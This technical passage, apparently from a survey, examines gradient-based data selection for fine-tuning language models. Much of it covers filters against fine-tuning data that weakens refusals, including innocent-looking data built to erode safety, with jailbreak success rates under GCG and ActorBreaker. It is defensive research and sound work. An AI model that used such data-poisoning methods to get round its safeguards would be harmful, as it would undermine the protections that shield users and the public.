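$$F(\theta) = -\log\sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid q)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid q)}$$

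where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. $F$ falls when the model shifts probability from the worse answer to the better one.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ProDS*, built a selection method on this target. Two models answer each target prompt and GPT-4 scores the answers. The method computes one set of gradients from correctly ordered pairs and another from pairs in the wrong order. A candidate that resembles the first set to degree $a$ and the second to degree $b$ gets the score

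$$s(z) = \lambda a - (1-\lambda)b$$

A random search sets a separate $\lambda$ for each candidate to maximize the total score. This is an odd choice because, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, a candidate's highest possible score is the larger of $a$ and $-b$, so a candidate that strongly resembles both sets would avoid the penalty. The search also stops after about 90 steps, which is very few for some 270,000 weights.

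The gains were small. With Llama 2 7B and 5% of the pool, the method scored 50.8 on MMLU and 56.6 on TyDiQA, compared with 50.2 and 56.2 for LESS. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, changing only the warm-up examples moved the TyDiQA results of LESS by about five points, so differences of half a point mean little. These benchmarks are also a poor test of preferences. Guo and colleagues note that MMLU answers are only option letters, which leave little to prefer, and they report a larger gain on BBH, where the answers include reasoning.

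### Weighting target examples by the model's own preferences

A developer who uses pairs also has to decide how much each pair should count. The gradient of the DPO target carries a factor of $\sigma(-\beta m)$, so pairs on which the model leans further towards the worse answer than the frozen copy does count for more. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, do roughly the opposite and give more weight to pairs that the model already gets right. For each pair they compute

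$$\pi_q = \frac{\bar p_\theta(y^+\mid q)}{\bar p_\theta(y^+\mid q) + \bar p_\theta(y^-\mid q)}$$

where $\bar p_\theta$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. The target gradient over $n$ pairs, and the score of a candidate $z$, are then

$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_q \pi_q\,\big(\nabla\bar\ell(q,y^+) - \nabla\bar\ell(q,y^-)\big), \qquad s(z) = \nabla \ell(z)^{\top} H^{-1} g$$

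where $\bar\ell$ is the loss per token. If the model gives the tokens of the better answer an average probability of 0.6 and those of the worse answer 0.4, the pair has a weight of 0.6. If the averages are 0.2 and 0.6, the weight is only 0.25.

Lin and colleagues argue that a small budget achieves more on behaviour that is already close to what the model does. They also prove that their weights give at least as large a first-order gain as equal weights. But they measure this gain by the average of $-\log(1-\pi_q)$, and $g$ is by construction the direction that raises this average fastest. If they had used the average of $\log \pi_q$, the same argument would have given weights of $1-\pi_q$, which favour the pairs the model gets wrong. The proof therefore doesn't show which pairs deserve more weight. If a developer builds the target set from the model's worst failures, Lin and colleagues' weights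 would count those failures least.

Each method selected 5% of the LESS pool for four models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. PRISM beat LESS in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, but it gained consistently only on TyDiQA, by 1.5 to 4.5 points. On MMLU, BBH and a set of competition maths problems, its results ranged from 3.6 points below LESS to 1.9 points above. On MMLU and BBH, Llama 2 7B did no better when trained on PRISM's selection than when trained on randomly selected data.

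The weights probably account for only part of this. PRISM also uses pairs and the inverse Hessian, which LESS does not. IF-Guide, which weights its target examples equally, came within 1.5 points of PRISM on TyDiQA for three of the four models. Lin and colleagues tested the removal of just the weights only when filtering out harmful examples, and there the full method gave the best result in seven of eight settings.

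### The case for keeping loss

Computing the loss takes one pass over each reference response and needs no sampling, judge or test programs. Loss also makes much better use of a small target set, because every token contributes a number, while a judged comparison contributes only a verdict. In the Mistral experiment, the win rate on 100 held-out prompts went from 39.5% to 52.8% and back to 42.8% over three consecutive epochs, while the AlpacaEval win rate moved by less than two points. For a win rate near 50% on $n$ prompts, the standard error is about $50/\sqrt{n}$ percentage points, which is 5 points for 100 prompts and 1 point for 2,500. A target set like the nine TyDiQA examples in LESS is too small to estimate a win rate.

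A quality target also reflects its grader's preferences. If the grader prefers long answers, the developer will select examples that teach the model to write at length, and the same grader will then give the model higher scores for its longer answers.

Some evidence suggests that loss tracks quality reasonably well when the training recipe stays fixed. In *Instruction Mining*, Cao, Kang and colleagues (2023) judge a fine-tuning dataset by the loss of the model trained on it, using reference answers from GPT-4. They compared three models of seven billion parameters on MT-Bench, a set of questions on which GPT-4 grades the answers out of 10. Llama 2 had a loss of 1.03 and a grade of 1.28, Vicuna 0.87 and 6.17, and Llama 2 Chat 0.80 and 6.27. Models with lower loss got higher grades, but this is an easy test, because Llama 2 had no chat training and almost any measure would have put it last.

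Cao and colleagues acknowledge that loss and benchmark scores do not always improve together. Training on their selected examples gave lower loss on the MT-Bench questions than training on random examples at all three dataset sizes they tried. Yet models trained on 10,000 selected and 10,000 random examples had nearly the same average score on four question-answering benchmarks (58.65 and 58.74, respectively).

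The contrast with the Mistral experiment may arise because the teams held different things constant. Cao and colleagues trained on different datasets for the same three epochs, while Kaur and colleagues compared different stages of training on one dataset, where the model's growing confidence can raise the loss. If so, loss is a better guide for choosing data than for deciding how long to train. Nayak and colleagues found that it is still an imperfect guide for choosing data.

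### When a quality target is worth its cost

A developer can run a small pilot to check whether loss is a good enough target for a particular task. They pick five or six subsets of equal size, including a random one, fine-tune a small model on each with the same recipe, and measure both the loss and the quality of the answers. If the subsets that give the lowest loss also give the best answers, loss is the better target because it takes less effort to measure. A direct quality target is worth the extra effort if the subsets rank differently by loss and by quality, the difference is larger than noise in the quality measure would explain, and the developer has a grader they trust and enough prompts to keep that noise small.

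Which replacement for loss to use depends on the task. Policy gradients suit tasks where a program can check the answer, provided the model already succeeds sometimes. Preference pairs suit open-ended writing, where a judge can compare answers more easily than grade them. Retraining for accuracy is practical only when the scoring model is very small.

When answers can vary, choosing the final checkpoint by answer quality is nearly always worthwhile, even if the developer selected the data by loss. Comparing all 15 Mistral checkpoints this way required judging 1,500 answers, just under twice as many as one AlpacaEval run.

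## Writing safety, privacy or robustness as a score

A developer can use preference pairs and graded samples to measure answer quality, and also to measure a requirement such as "refuse to help with crimes". Other target functions cover private data and groups of users the model serves badly. In every case, the developer has to replace a written requirement with a number that changes smoothly with the model's parameters.

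A model's refusal to help with crimes can be measured by the share of criminal requests it answers. Like accuracy, this share has no useful gradient, but the probability of a particular unsafe answer or refusal does. The developer therefore writes some requests with answers of both kinds, defines $F$ from the probabilities of those answers, and decides whether $F$ should rise or fall. Each candidate $z$ gets the usual score, $\langle \nabla F, \nabla L(z)\rangle$, which is positive if training on $z$ lowers $F$.

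A score never fully captures safety, privacy or robustness. For example, a model can give a low probability to the unsafe answer in the target set and still write a different unsafe answer.

### Unsafe answers against refusals

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, built a target from just ten harmful requests, each with one unsafe answer and one safe answer, such as a refusal. As a function of the parameters, their contrast is roughly

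$$F(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q}\big[\ell_{10}(q, y^{\text{unsafe}},\theta) - \ell_{10}(q, y^{\text{safe}},\theta)\big], \qquad \nabla F = g_{\text{harm}} - g_{\text{safe}}$$

where $\ell_{10}$ is the loss on the first ten tokens of the answer, and $g_{\text{harm}}$ and $g_{\text{safe}}$ are the average gradients of the unsafe and safe answers. (They also scale each gradient to length one.) $F$ is high when the refusals are more probable than the unsafe answers. The developer wants to keep it high, and so discards the candidates with the highest scores.

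Subtracting the gradient of the refusals cancels whatever the two kinds of answer have in common. Suppose $g_{\text{harm}}$ is (3, 1) and $g_{\text{safe}}$ is (3, −1), where the first entry reflects something harmless, such as replying in fluent English. A candidate with gradient (1, 0) scores 3 against the unsafe answers alone and looks dangerous, although it makes the refusals more likely by just as much. It scores 0 against the contrast $g_{\text{harm}} - g_{\text{safe}}$, which is (0, 2). When He and colleagues ranked examples using only the unsafe answers, the lowest-ranked examples damaged refusals at least as much as the highest-ranked ones.

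The subtraction may matter less when the target set is large and varied. Reddy and colleagues used 43,469 unsafe responses and no refusals, grouped the responses into clusters, and got better results than with the subtraction.

The contrast is also closely related to the DPO target. At the start of fine-tuning, the model is identical to its frozen copy, so the margin $m$ is zero for every pair and the DPO gradient is proportional to $g_{\text{safe}} - g_{\text{harm}}$. This gives the same ranking as the contrast, but in reverse order. The two differ later in fine-tuning because the contrast still weights all pairs equally and DPO does not.

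He and colleagues use only ten tokens because the opening of an answer usually shows whether the model will comply. Relying on the opening is also the target's main weakness. A model also learns to start answering at once from innocent examples, such as short factual questions, and the contrast may penalise those. A developer who removes too many of them could produce a model that refuses harmless requests.

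### Sampled answers with a judge's scores

The contrast needs someone to write the bad answers in advance. That is awkward for a loose requirement such as "don't be malicious", which a model can violate in ways that nobody thought to write down. The alternative is the policy-gradient target already described for answer quality, with a judge scoring the model's answers to open questions. With $K$ answers to each of $n$ questions, and $r_{qk}$ as the judge's score for answer $k$ to question $q$, the target gradient is

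$$\nabla F \approx \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{q}\sum_{k}\big(r_{qk} - \bar r_q\big)\,\nabla\ell(q, y_{qk},\theta)$$

Here $\bar r_q$ is the average score for that question. If a high score means good behaviour, the developer keeps the candidates with the highest inner products.

Paulo and colleagues took ten answers per question and, as in the formula, subtracted each question's mean score from the scores of its answers. If three answers to one question score 8, 8 and 2, their weights are 2, 2 and −4. Because the weights sum to zero, anything the three answers share, such as their subject or the fact that they give advice, cancels out. Subtracting the average over all questions would not cancel these shared features. Answers to a question that invites bad behaviour would mostly get negative weights, and the target would partly measure whether a candidate resembles answers to that question.

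The developer needs only questions, a judge and a model that sometimes misbehaves, just as a quality target needs a model that sometimes succeeds. Paulo and colleagues sampled from a model they had already fine-tuned on bad advice. A developer who wants to screen a pool before training on it starts with a well-behaved model and gets ten acceptable answers to every question. The resulting weights are close to zero or reflect the judge's minor preferences.

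One option is a trial run on the unfiltered pool, which takes as much compute as the training it is meant to protect. Using bad answers from a different model takes less compute but is risky. Reddy and colleagues found that the gradients of one model's responses do not always carry over to another's.

### Movement along an internal direction

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token the model reads or writes. Many traits seem to correspond roughly to a direction in the space of activations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how to find such a direction from only a description of the trait. The method takes the average activation for responses that show the trait and subtracts the average for responses that don't. The further the activation at the end of a prompt lies along the resulting direction $v$,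 the more strongly the response tends to show the trait.

That distance can be the target. With $a(x,\theta)$ as the activation on a test input $x$, the version in Kowal and colleagues is

$$F(\theta) = \langle v,\, a(x,\theta)\rangle, \qquad \nabla F(\theta) = J(x)^{\top} v$$

where $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the activation with respect to the parameters. If $v$ stands for malice, the developer wants $F$ to fall and keeps high scores. No particular bad answer enters the formula, so a candidate gets no credit or blame for sharing its vocabulary.

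Computing this takes a gradient for every candidate, like the targets above. Kowal and colleagues derive a cheaper score in two steps. Ignoring curvature, the influence of candidate $z$ is

$$v^{\top} J(x)\, J(z)^{\top}\, \nabla_a L(z)$$

where $\nabla_a L(z)$ is the gradient of the candidate's loss with respect to its own activation. The product $J(x)J(z)^{\top}$ describes how a parameter update that shifts the activation on the candidate also shifts it on the test input. They replace this product with the identity matrix, as though the two activations moved together. They then approximate what is left by comparing the candidate's response $c$ with the response $c'$ that the model itself would give to the same prompt $s$:

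$$d(z) = v^{\top}\big[a(s,c) - a(s,c')\big]$$

The sign flips because training moves an activation against its gradient. A large $d(z)$ means the candidate shows more of the trait than the model would by itself, so the developer discards it. Dropping the second term and scoring only the candidate's activation takes even less compute, but this score does not distinguish a response that would change the model from one the model would have written anyway.

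The identity matrix is a reasonable substitute only if the candidates resemble the test inputs. It is much less reasonable when the candidates are maths problems and the test questions are about revenge, and Kowal and colleagues found that the scores that need less compute became unreliable in roughly that situation. A weakness of the full version is that $v$ stays fixed while training changes the model. If the model comes to represent the trait differently, $F$ can fall while the behaviour stays the same.

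### The worst-served group

Robustness can mean several things. In data selection it often means that the model should not fail a particular group of users or inputs while its average looks fine. If $L_g$ is the average loss on group $g$, the literal target is the largest of these losses:

$$F(\theta) = \max_{g} L_g(\theta)$$

The gradient of the worst-group loss is the gradient of whichever group currently has the highest loss, so the other groups don't affect it. An example that helps the worst group a little but badly hurts the second worst therefore gets a good score, and after training the two groups may swap places.

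Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, therefore spread the weight over all the groups according to their losses. In gradient form, their weighting corresponds to

$$F_\beta(\theta) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{g} e^{\beta L_g(\theta)}, \qquad \nabla F_\beta = \sum_g w_g\,\nabla L_g, \qquad w_g = \frac{e^{\beta L_g}}{\sum_{h} e^{\beta L_h}}$$

Suppose three groups have losses of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.4. With $\beta = 1$, the value that Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues used, the weights are 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20. With $\beta = 10$ they are 0.88, 0.12 and almost zero, which is close to taking the plain maximum. As $\beta$ approaches zero, every group gets the same weight.

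The developer needs group labels for the target set but not for the pool, which saves a great deal of labelling. But the target protects only the groups that someone thought to label. No target can protect every possible group, because the examples a model gets wrong also form a group, and its accuracy on that group is zero.

Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues worked with classifiers. Comparing losses between groups is harder when fine-tuning language models, because one group's reference responses may be less predictable than another's if they are more varied or in a different language. That group could then have the highest loss even if the model works well for it. Subtracting each group's loss under a reference model would be a sensible precaution.

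### An example's effect on its own loss

The other targets ask what a candidate does to some separate set of examples. For privacy, the concern is often the candidate itself: will the model memorise this record so well that someone can get it back out? Self-influence replaces the target set with the candidate, so that $F$ is $L(z,\theta)$ and the one-step score becomes

$$s(z) = \langle \nabla L(z),\, \nabla L(z)\rangle = \lVert \nabla L(z)\rVert^2$$

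which is the squared length of the candidate's gradient. Garima and colleagues sum it over checkpoints, as TracIn does for any test point. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, use a stricter definition, which compares the average loss on a record between models trained without it and models trained with it. That takes many training runs (they used 1,000), whereas the squared length takes one gradient per candidate and no extra data.

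There is some theory behind the squared length. Differential privacy is a formal guarantee that the result of a computation would look nearly the same without any one person's record, and training methods achieve it by adding random noise. Feldman and Zrnic (2020), in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, show that if a training step adds up the examples' gradients and then adds Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the privacy loss of record $i$ in that step is

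$$\rho_i = \frac{\alpha\,\lVert g_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $g_i$ is its gradient and $\alpha$ is a constant from the definition of privacy loss. A record with a gradient half as long loses a quarter as much privacy. But ordinary fine-tuning adds no such noise, so the formula gives no bound there. Even with noise, Feldman and Zrnic warn that a small $\rho_i$ is not by itself a formal guarantee for that person, because $\rho_i$ depends on the sensitive record. Capping the squared length is a rule of thumb.

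Near-duplicates are the biggest problem with a cap on self-influence. If a pool contains five slightly different copies of a customer's complaint, removing one copy barely changes what the model learns, so each copy has low self-influence. Meeus and colleagues found that such records had about a third of the self-influence of unique ones but were far easier to extract. Computing the gradients before training does not help much, because each copy may still pass the cap on its own, even though five steps in almost the same direction teach the model far more than one. The developer should therefore remove near-duplicates first.

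The score is also high for examples that are odd but not private. Garima and colleagues used high self-influence to find mislabelled images. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) describes the usual remedy for outliers with overestimated influence, which is to use cosine similarity. That remedy doesn't work here because the cosine similarity of any gradient with itself is 1.

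A developer who knows which strings must not leak, such as a list of account numbers, can use the loss on those strings as the target and discard candidate examples that lower it. *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data* (Liu and Yang, 2024) uses influence functions to trace leaks to training examples. Liu and Yang found that a few tokens with very large gradients could dominate the scores, so they reduced the weight of those tokens.

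### Five candidates under four rules

Suppose a model has two parameters and the developer may keep two of five candidates. The gradient of the validation loss is (1, 0.5). The harm contrast is (0, 2), as in the example above, and the gradient of the worst-served group's loss is (0.5, −0.5). A judge's scores or an internal direction would each add another pair of numbers, and the arithmetic would be the same.

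| Candidate | Loss gradient | Validation loss | Harm contrast | Worst group | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| B | (0.8, 0.9) | 1.25 | 1.8 | −0.05 | 1.45 |
| C | (0.7, 0.4) | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| D | (0.1, −0.8) | −0.30 | −1.6 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| E | (0.3, 0) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Using validation loss, the developer keeps B and A, which have the highest scores. Using the harm contrast, the developer keeps D and E, which have the lowest, and using the worst group's loss, D and A. For privacy, the developer could still rank by validation loss but exclude every candidate with a squared length above 0.8, which would replace B and A with C and E.

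B is the best candidate for validation loss but is not selected under any of the other three rules. The second entry of its gradient is large, at 0.9, and contributes 0.45 to its validation score. The harm contrast lies entirely along the second parameter, so the same entry makes B the most harmful candidate in the pool. The worst group's loss falls when the second parameter moves the other way, so B's second entry cancels its gain on the first. Because both entries are large, B's gradient is also the longest of the five.

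To first order, the effects of two candidates add, so D and E together leave validation loss unchanged (−0.30 plus 0.30). D and A score −1.4 on the harm contrast, nearly as good as the −1.6 for D and E, and they also lower validation loss. A developer who cares about both measures has to combine targets to identify D and A as a compromise.

These numbers were chosen to make the targets disagree, so they illustrate the mechanism but are not evidence about real data. Small changes would alter the result. For example, with a cap of 0.85 instead of 0.8, the privacy rule would keep A and C. The result also depends on the estimator. Under cosine similarity, selecting by validation loss would keep C and A, because part of B's lead comes from the length of its gradient.

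Two targets lead to the same selection when their gradients are parallel, because one set of scores is then a multiple of the other. If the worst group's gradient were (0.4, 0.2), every worst-group score would be 0.4 times the validation score, and B and A would be kept under both targets. The harm contrast is a quantity to raise, so its gradient would have to point the opposite way, for instance along (−2, −1). Self-influence has no target gradient shared across candidates, so a cap on it leaves the selection unchanged only if the most useful candidates happen to have short gradients.

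A developer can compute the cosine between two targets' gradients before scoring any candidates. In the example, the cosine between the validation gradient and the worst group's gradient is 0.32. A cosine near 1 means that switching targets will probably change the selection little. A low cosine is harder to interpret, because small target sets give noisy gradients. Splitting one target set in half and computing the cosine between the halves' gradients shows how much of the difference between targets is noise. The effect of switching also depends on the pool. If the pool contained only A, C and E and the budget were one candidate, both targets would keep A despite the low cosine.

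## Removing examples that weaken refusal of harmful requests

Developers usually train a chat model to refuse harmful requests before they release it, and customers then fine-tune it for their own purposes. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that this fine-tuning can weaken the refusals even when the customer's data is ordinary. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat for one epoch on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions, and gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after. GPT-4 graded the answers for harmfulness, and the share with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Fine-tuning on Dolly, another public set, weakened refusals somewhat less.

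Mixing refusals into the training data only partly worked. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful responses to 21.8% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on Alpaca with 250 refusals added, and to 22.1% with 1,000 added. Screening the data for harmful text doesn't solve the problem either, because ordinary instruction data contains so little of it. A safety target can do better in principle, because it scores each example by its effect on refusals.

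He et al. used their harm contrast to identify a small subset of harmless-looking examples that weakened refusals far more than a random sample of the same size. Many of these examples were lists or mathematics problems. For filtering, the lowest-scoring examples matter more. After training on the 100 Alpaca examples with the lowest scores, Llama 2 answered 3.8% of harmful requests, compared with 13% after training on 100 random ones.

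They repeated the test on the mathematics problems in GSM8K. The rate was 19.4% after training on the lowest-scoring 100 problems and 41% after training on a random 100, though both figures varied a lot between runs. Accuracy on new problems was 18.4% before training, 19.2% after the safer selection and 21.0% after the random one. He and colleagues call these scores similar, and given the noise they may be. But the safer selection raised accuracy by only 0.8 points, less than a third of the 2.6-point gain from the random one, so it is worth measuring accuracy as well as safety.

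### Filtering a dataset of nearly a million examples

Most fine-tuning sets have far more than a hundred examples. Reddy and colleagues tested the idea at a realistic size by filtering Tulu 3, which has 939,343 examples, to create a dataset they call SafeTulu. They used Qwen 3 0.6B, a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, to compute the gradients of every Tulu 3 example and of 43,469 unsafe responses from SafeRLHF, a public dataset. They scored each Tulu 3 example by its similarity to the nearest cluster of unsafe responses and removed the highest-scoring 20%, about 188,000 examples.

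To save computation, Reddy and colleagues' scoring method, SimpleLoRIF, computes gradients only for the last four of the model's transformer blocks (the repeated units that make up the network), so the backward pass can stop early. It also compresses each layer's gradient to 64 numbers. Scoring all of Tulu 3 took about an hour on eight H100 processors. They chose four blocks after a test in which they used gradients to predict which mathematics questions a model would newly get right. Using four blocks cut computing time by 92% with little loss of accuracy, but the test did not involve safety.

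They then fine-tuned four models on the filtered data, with three runs for each. For comparison, they trained the same models on all of Tulu 3 and on three other versions with 20% of the examples removed, one at random, one by a content judge, and one by the harm contrast of He and colleagues. The judge was Qwen 3 8B, which graded the text of each example for unsafe content.

The table gives the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests that a model answered unsafely under a given attack. GCG is an automated attack that uses a single prompt, and ActorBreaker uses a conversation of several turns.

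| Attack | Model | All data | Random removal | Content judge | Harm contrast | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
| GCG | Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
| GCG | Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| GCG | Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |
| ActorBreaker | Qwen 3 1.7B | 43.0 | 41.7 | 39.7 | 42.0 | 36.3 |
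| ActorBreaker | Llama 3.2 1B | 42.7 | 43.3 | 41.7 | 43.3 | 39.7 |
| ActorBreaker | Olmo 2 1B | 47.0 | 46.0 | 45.7 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| ActorBreaker | Llama 3.1 8B | 41.7 | 43.7 | 43.3 | 41.3 | 37.7 |

SafeTulu gave the lowest rate in all eight rows, which is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the effect is smaller than the paper's advertised reduction of "up to 22%" suggests. That figure is the relative reduction for Qwen on GCG, which is a fall of 10.7 percentage points. The rate for Llama 3.1 8B had a relative fall of 40%, from 11.7% to 7.0%, but removing examples at random lowered it to 9.7%, so the choice of examples may account for only 2.7 points of the fall. Under ActorBreaker, the rates fell by between 3.0 and 6.7 points, and every model still answered more than a third of the requests unsafely.

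Reddy and colleagues report no attack success rates for the models before fine-tuning. The table therefore shows that models resist these attacks better when trained on SafeTulu than on Tulu 3, but not how much of fine-tuning's damage SafeTulu avoids.

### Is the content judge a fair comparison?

The content judge may have been less useful at this budget than the table suggests. It graded examples from 0 to 5, and Reddy and colleagues chose at random among examples tied at the cut-off. The judge removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of the examples in each of seven Tulu 3 subsets, which cover mathematics, code, tables and science. Reddy and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the judge responds only to surface content, but the random draw seems a simpler explanation. If nearly all the examples in those subsets got the same harmless grade, a draw that took about 15.5% of the tied examples would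 remove about that share of each subset.

On that reading, the judge found fault with only about 5% of the pool, and nearly three quarters of its removals were random. That would explain why it did only slightly better than random removal on three of the four models under GCG. It also fits what happened when Reddy and colleagues varied the share removed for Llama 3.2 1B:

| Share removed | GCG, content judge | GCG, gradient filter |
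|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| 5% | 36.3 | 35.0 |
| 10% | 35.0 | 33.7 |
| 20% | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| 40% | 43.0 | 39.0 |

When the two filters remove 5% or 10% of the pool, the difference between them is within noise. At 20% the gradient filter does better, because it can still rank examples that the judge rates as harmless. The gap is 8.7 points when both remove 20%, and 4.7 points when each removes the percentage that works best for it. A developer who plans to remove only a few per cent of a pool could reasonably start with a judge.

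Removing 40% of the examples eliminated the gradient filter's benefit. Reddy and colleagues suggest that, past some point, filtering removes examples that support safe behaviour. They varied the share removed for only one model, so 20% may not be the best share for other models or pools.

### Usefulness and unnecessary refusals

A model that refuses everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so evaluating a safety filter also requires harmless requests. Reddy and colleagues used OR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses requests it should answer. Training on SafeTulu instead of all of Tulu 3 changed this rate from 65.3% to 65.1% for Qwen, from 70.9% to 67.1% for Llama 3.2 1B, from 49.5% to 51.1% for Olmo and from 68.6% to 66.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. The lower attack success rates therefore did not come from a general increase in refusals. However, the models refuse harmless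 requests very often with or without the filter, and a developer would need another way to reduce these refusals.

The filter also caused little loss of ability. Across six benchmarks of general knowledge, following instructions, programming, mathematics and medicine, no model trained on SafeTulu scored more than one point below the same model trained on all the data. This is weak evidence for the smallest models, because their scores had little room to fall. Olmo solved about 10% of the problems in MATH 500 even when trained on the full dataset.

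Qwen appeared to improve on all six benchmarks, including by 8.9 points on instruction-following and 5.5 on GSM8K. Much of this gain is probably noise, because the three Qwen runs on the full data varied widely, with standard errors of 7.4 and 8.2 points on those two benchmarks. Removing examples at random also gave nearly the same gain on instruction-following.

### What the safety target removes

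The two filters disagreed most about examples whose text gives no hint of danger. In NuminaMath, a subset of mathematics problems that the model solves partly by running Python code, the gradient filter more often removed examples in which the code failed with an error message. In a set of persona-based word problems, it more often removed stories that require a series of simple arithmetic steps and kept problems that set up and solve equations. In another subset, PersonaHub, it tended to remove requests to "write a Python function" and keep calculus problems.

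Reddy and colleagues suggest a possible common explanation, that direct answers teach the model a habit of complying at once, which makes it easier to talk into something harmful. *DataShield* (2026) gives this some support using a different method. It scores ordinary examples by how far they shift the model along an internal direction that separates complying from refusing. Training on examples with a large shift weakened safety, while training on those with a small shift largely preserved it.

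Reddy and colleagues call these patterns suggestive and don't claim that the features cause the damage. The removal rates support this caution. The filter removed only 7.9% of NuminaMath. Examples with error messages were 1.71 times as likely to be removed, a rate of about 13%, which is still below the 20% average for the whole pool. The filter therefore removed failed code only slightly more readily than other examples in a subset that it mostly kept.

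The findings about code also differ between datasets. The filter was more likely to remove simple programming tasks in PersonaHub, but in CodeAlpaca it was slightly more likely to keep responses with runnable code and more often removed general discussions of software architecture. Length doesn't explain the removals either, since the removed examples were clearly shorter in only six of eleven large subsets.

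The filter also does not treat mathematics as dangerous in general, although a reader of He and colleagues might expect it to. It removed 19.4% of a subset built around GSM8K, which is about average, and a far smaller share of NuminaMath. A developer who deleted all mathematics and lists would lose useful data for an uncertain gain. A more direct test would be to remove only the examples with a suspected feature, retrain, and see whether attack success falls. Reddy and colleagues released their data partly so that others could run this test.

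More surprisingly, the gradient filter removed data meant to make the model safer. It discarded 39.4% of WildJailbreak and 41.0% of WildGuardMix, about twice the average rate, though both subsets deal with harmful requests. In one case it removed a one-line refusal, and in another it kept a refusal that went on to suggest a legal alternative.

The target set probably explains this. It consists only of unsafe responses, so a refusal can score highly because it is about the same subject. The harm contrast should avoid this problem, but it gave worse results overall. The loss of refusals might also help explain why removing 40% of the pool did so badly. An easy experiment would be to exempt the safety subsets from filtering, since the released tool lets users choose which subsets to filter.

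An example that scores badly can be rewritten instead of deleted. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) compares deleting influential examples with giving them more weight and with rewriting their responses to encourage or discourage refusal. Rewriting could in principle keep a useful programming task while changing whatever in the answer weakens refusals, but someone would have to identify the cause first.

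The choice of unsafe responses also matters, and Reddy and colleagues tried only one set. Qi and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning weakened some refusals more than others, and those about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were among the worst affected. A target set with few examples of fraud would do little to protect refusals about fraud. SafeRLHF labels its responses by type of harm, so a developer could check which types a target set covers or build one for a single type.

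### When the pool contains harmful examples

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models has a harder problem, because some customers will upload harmful data, knowingly or not. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, designed a filter for this case. Their target needs no written answers at all. For one harmful request $q$, they compare the scores the model gives to two possible first words of its reply:

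$$F(\theta) = \text{logit}_\theta(\text{“I”}\mid q) - \text{logit}_\theta(\text{“Sure”}\mid q)$$

A logit is the score the model gives a word before converting scores to probabilities. Refusals often start with "I" and compliant answers with "Sure", so $F$ is high when the model is more likely to refuse. The developer therefore discards the examples with the highest influence scores.

Hu and colleagues decide how much data to remove after testing the model. They first fine-tune on all the data and run a safety test, and they stop if the model passes. If it fails, they score the examples. When two overlapping bell curves fit the distribution of scores much better than one, they treat the curve with the higher scores as the harmful examples and remove the examples above a cutoff between the two. They then retrain, test safety and usefulness, and adjust the cutoff if the model fails either test.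 Scoring takes about as long as one epoch of fine-tuning, and a single cutoff was enough in most of their experiments.

The main tests fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the model then answered unsafely. OpenAI Moderation and Llama Guard are content filters.

| Added examples | No defence | OpenAI Moderation | Llama Guard | Refusals mixed in | GradShield |
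|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful answers | 98 | 75 | 7 | 93 | 1 |
| Toxic dialogues | 16 | 21 | 11 | 0 | 6 |
| Harmful effect, harmless wording | 75 | 29 | 53 | 8 | 1 |

On openly harmful examples, Llama Guard did nearly as well as GradShield and needed no gradients. The gap was much larger on innocent-looking examples that earlier researchers had designed to weaken refusals. Mixing in refusals worked well for two kinds of data but barely helped with openly harmful answers. SEAL, which uses a second objective to learn weights for the examples, left the rate at 98% on the openly harmful data. With GradShield, the summaries were as good as those produced without any defence.

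GradShield was less effective when most of the data was harmful. With 90% harmful examples, the rate was still 25% after two rounds of filtering, so the abstract's claim of staying below 6% doesn't hold for every experiment in the paper.

These results are impressive, but the problem is easier than the one SafeTulu addresses. Harmful examples that someone has added to a set of dialogue summaries tend to form a separate group, which is why fitting two curves works. Examples in a pool of ordinary instructions range from slightly helpful to slightly damaging, with no separate group and no natural cutoff. GradShield's near-perfect rates are therefore a poor guide to what filtering can do for ordinary data.

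### How much damage selection can prevent

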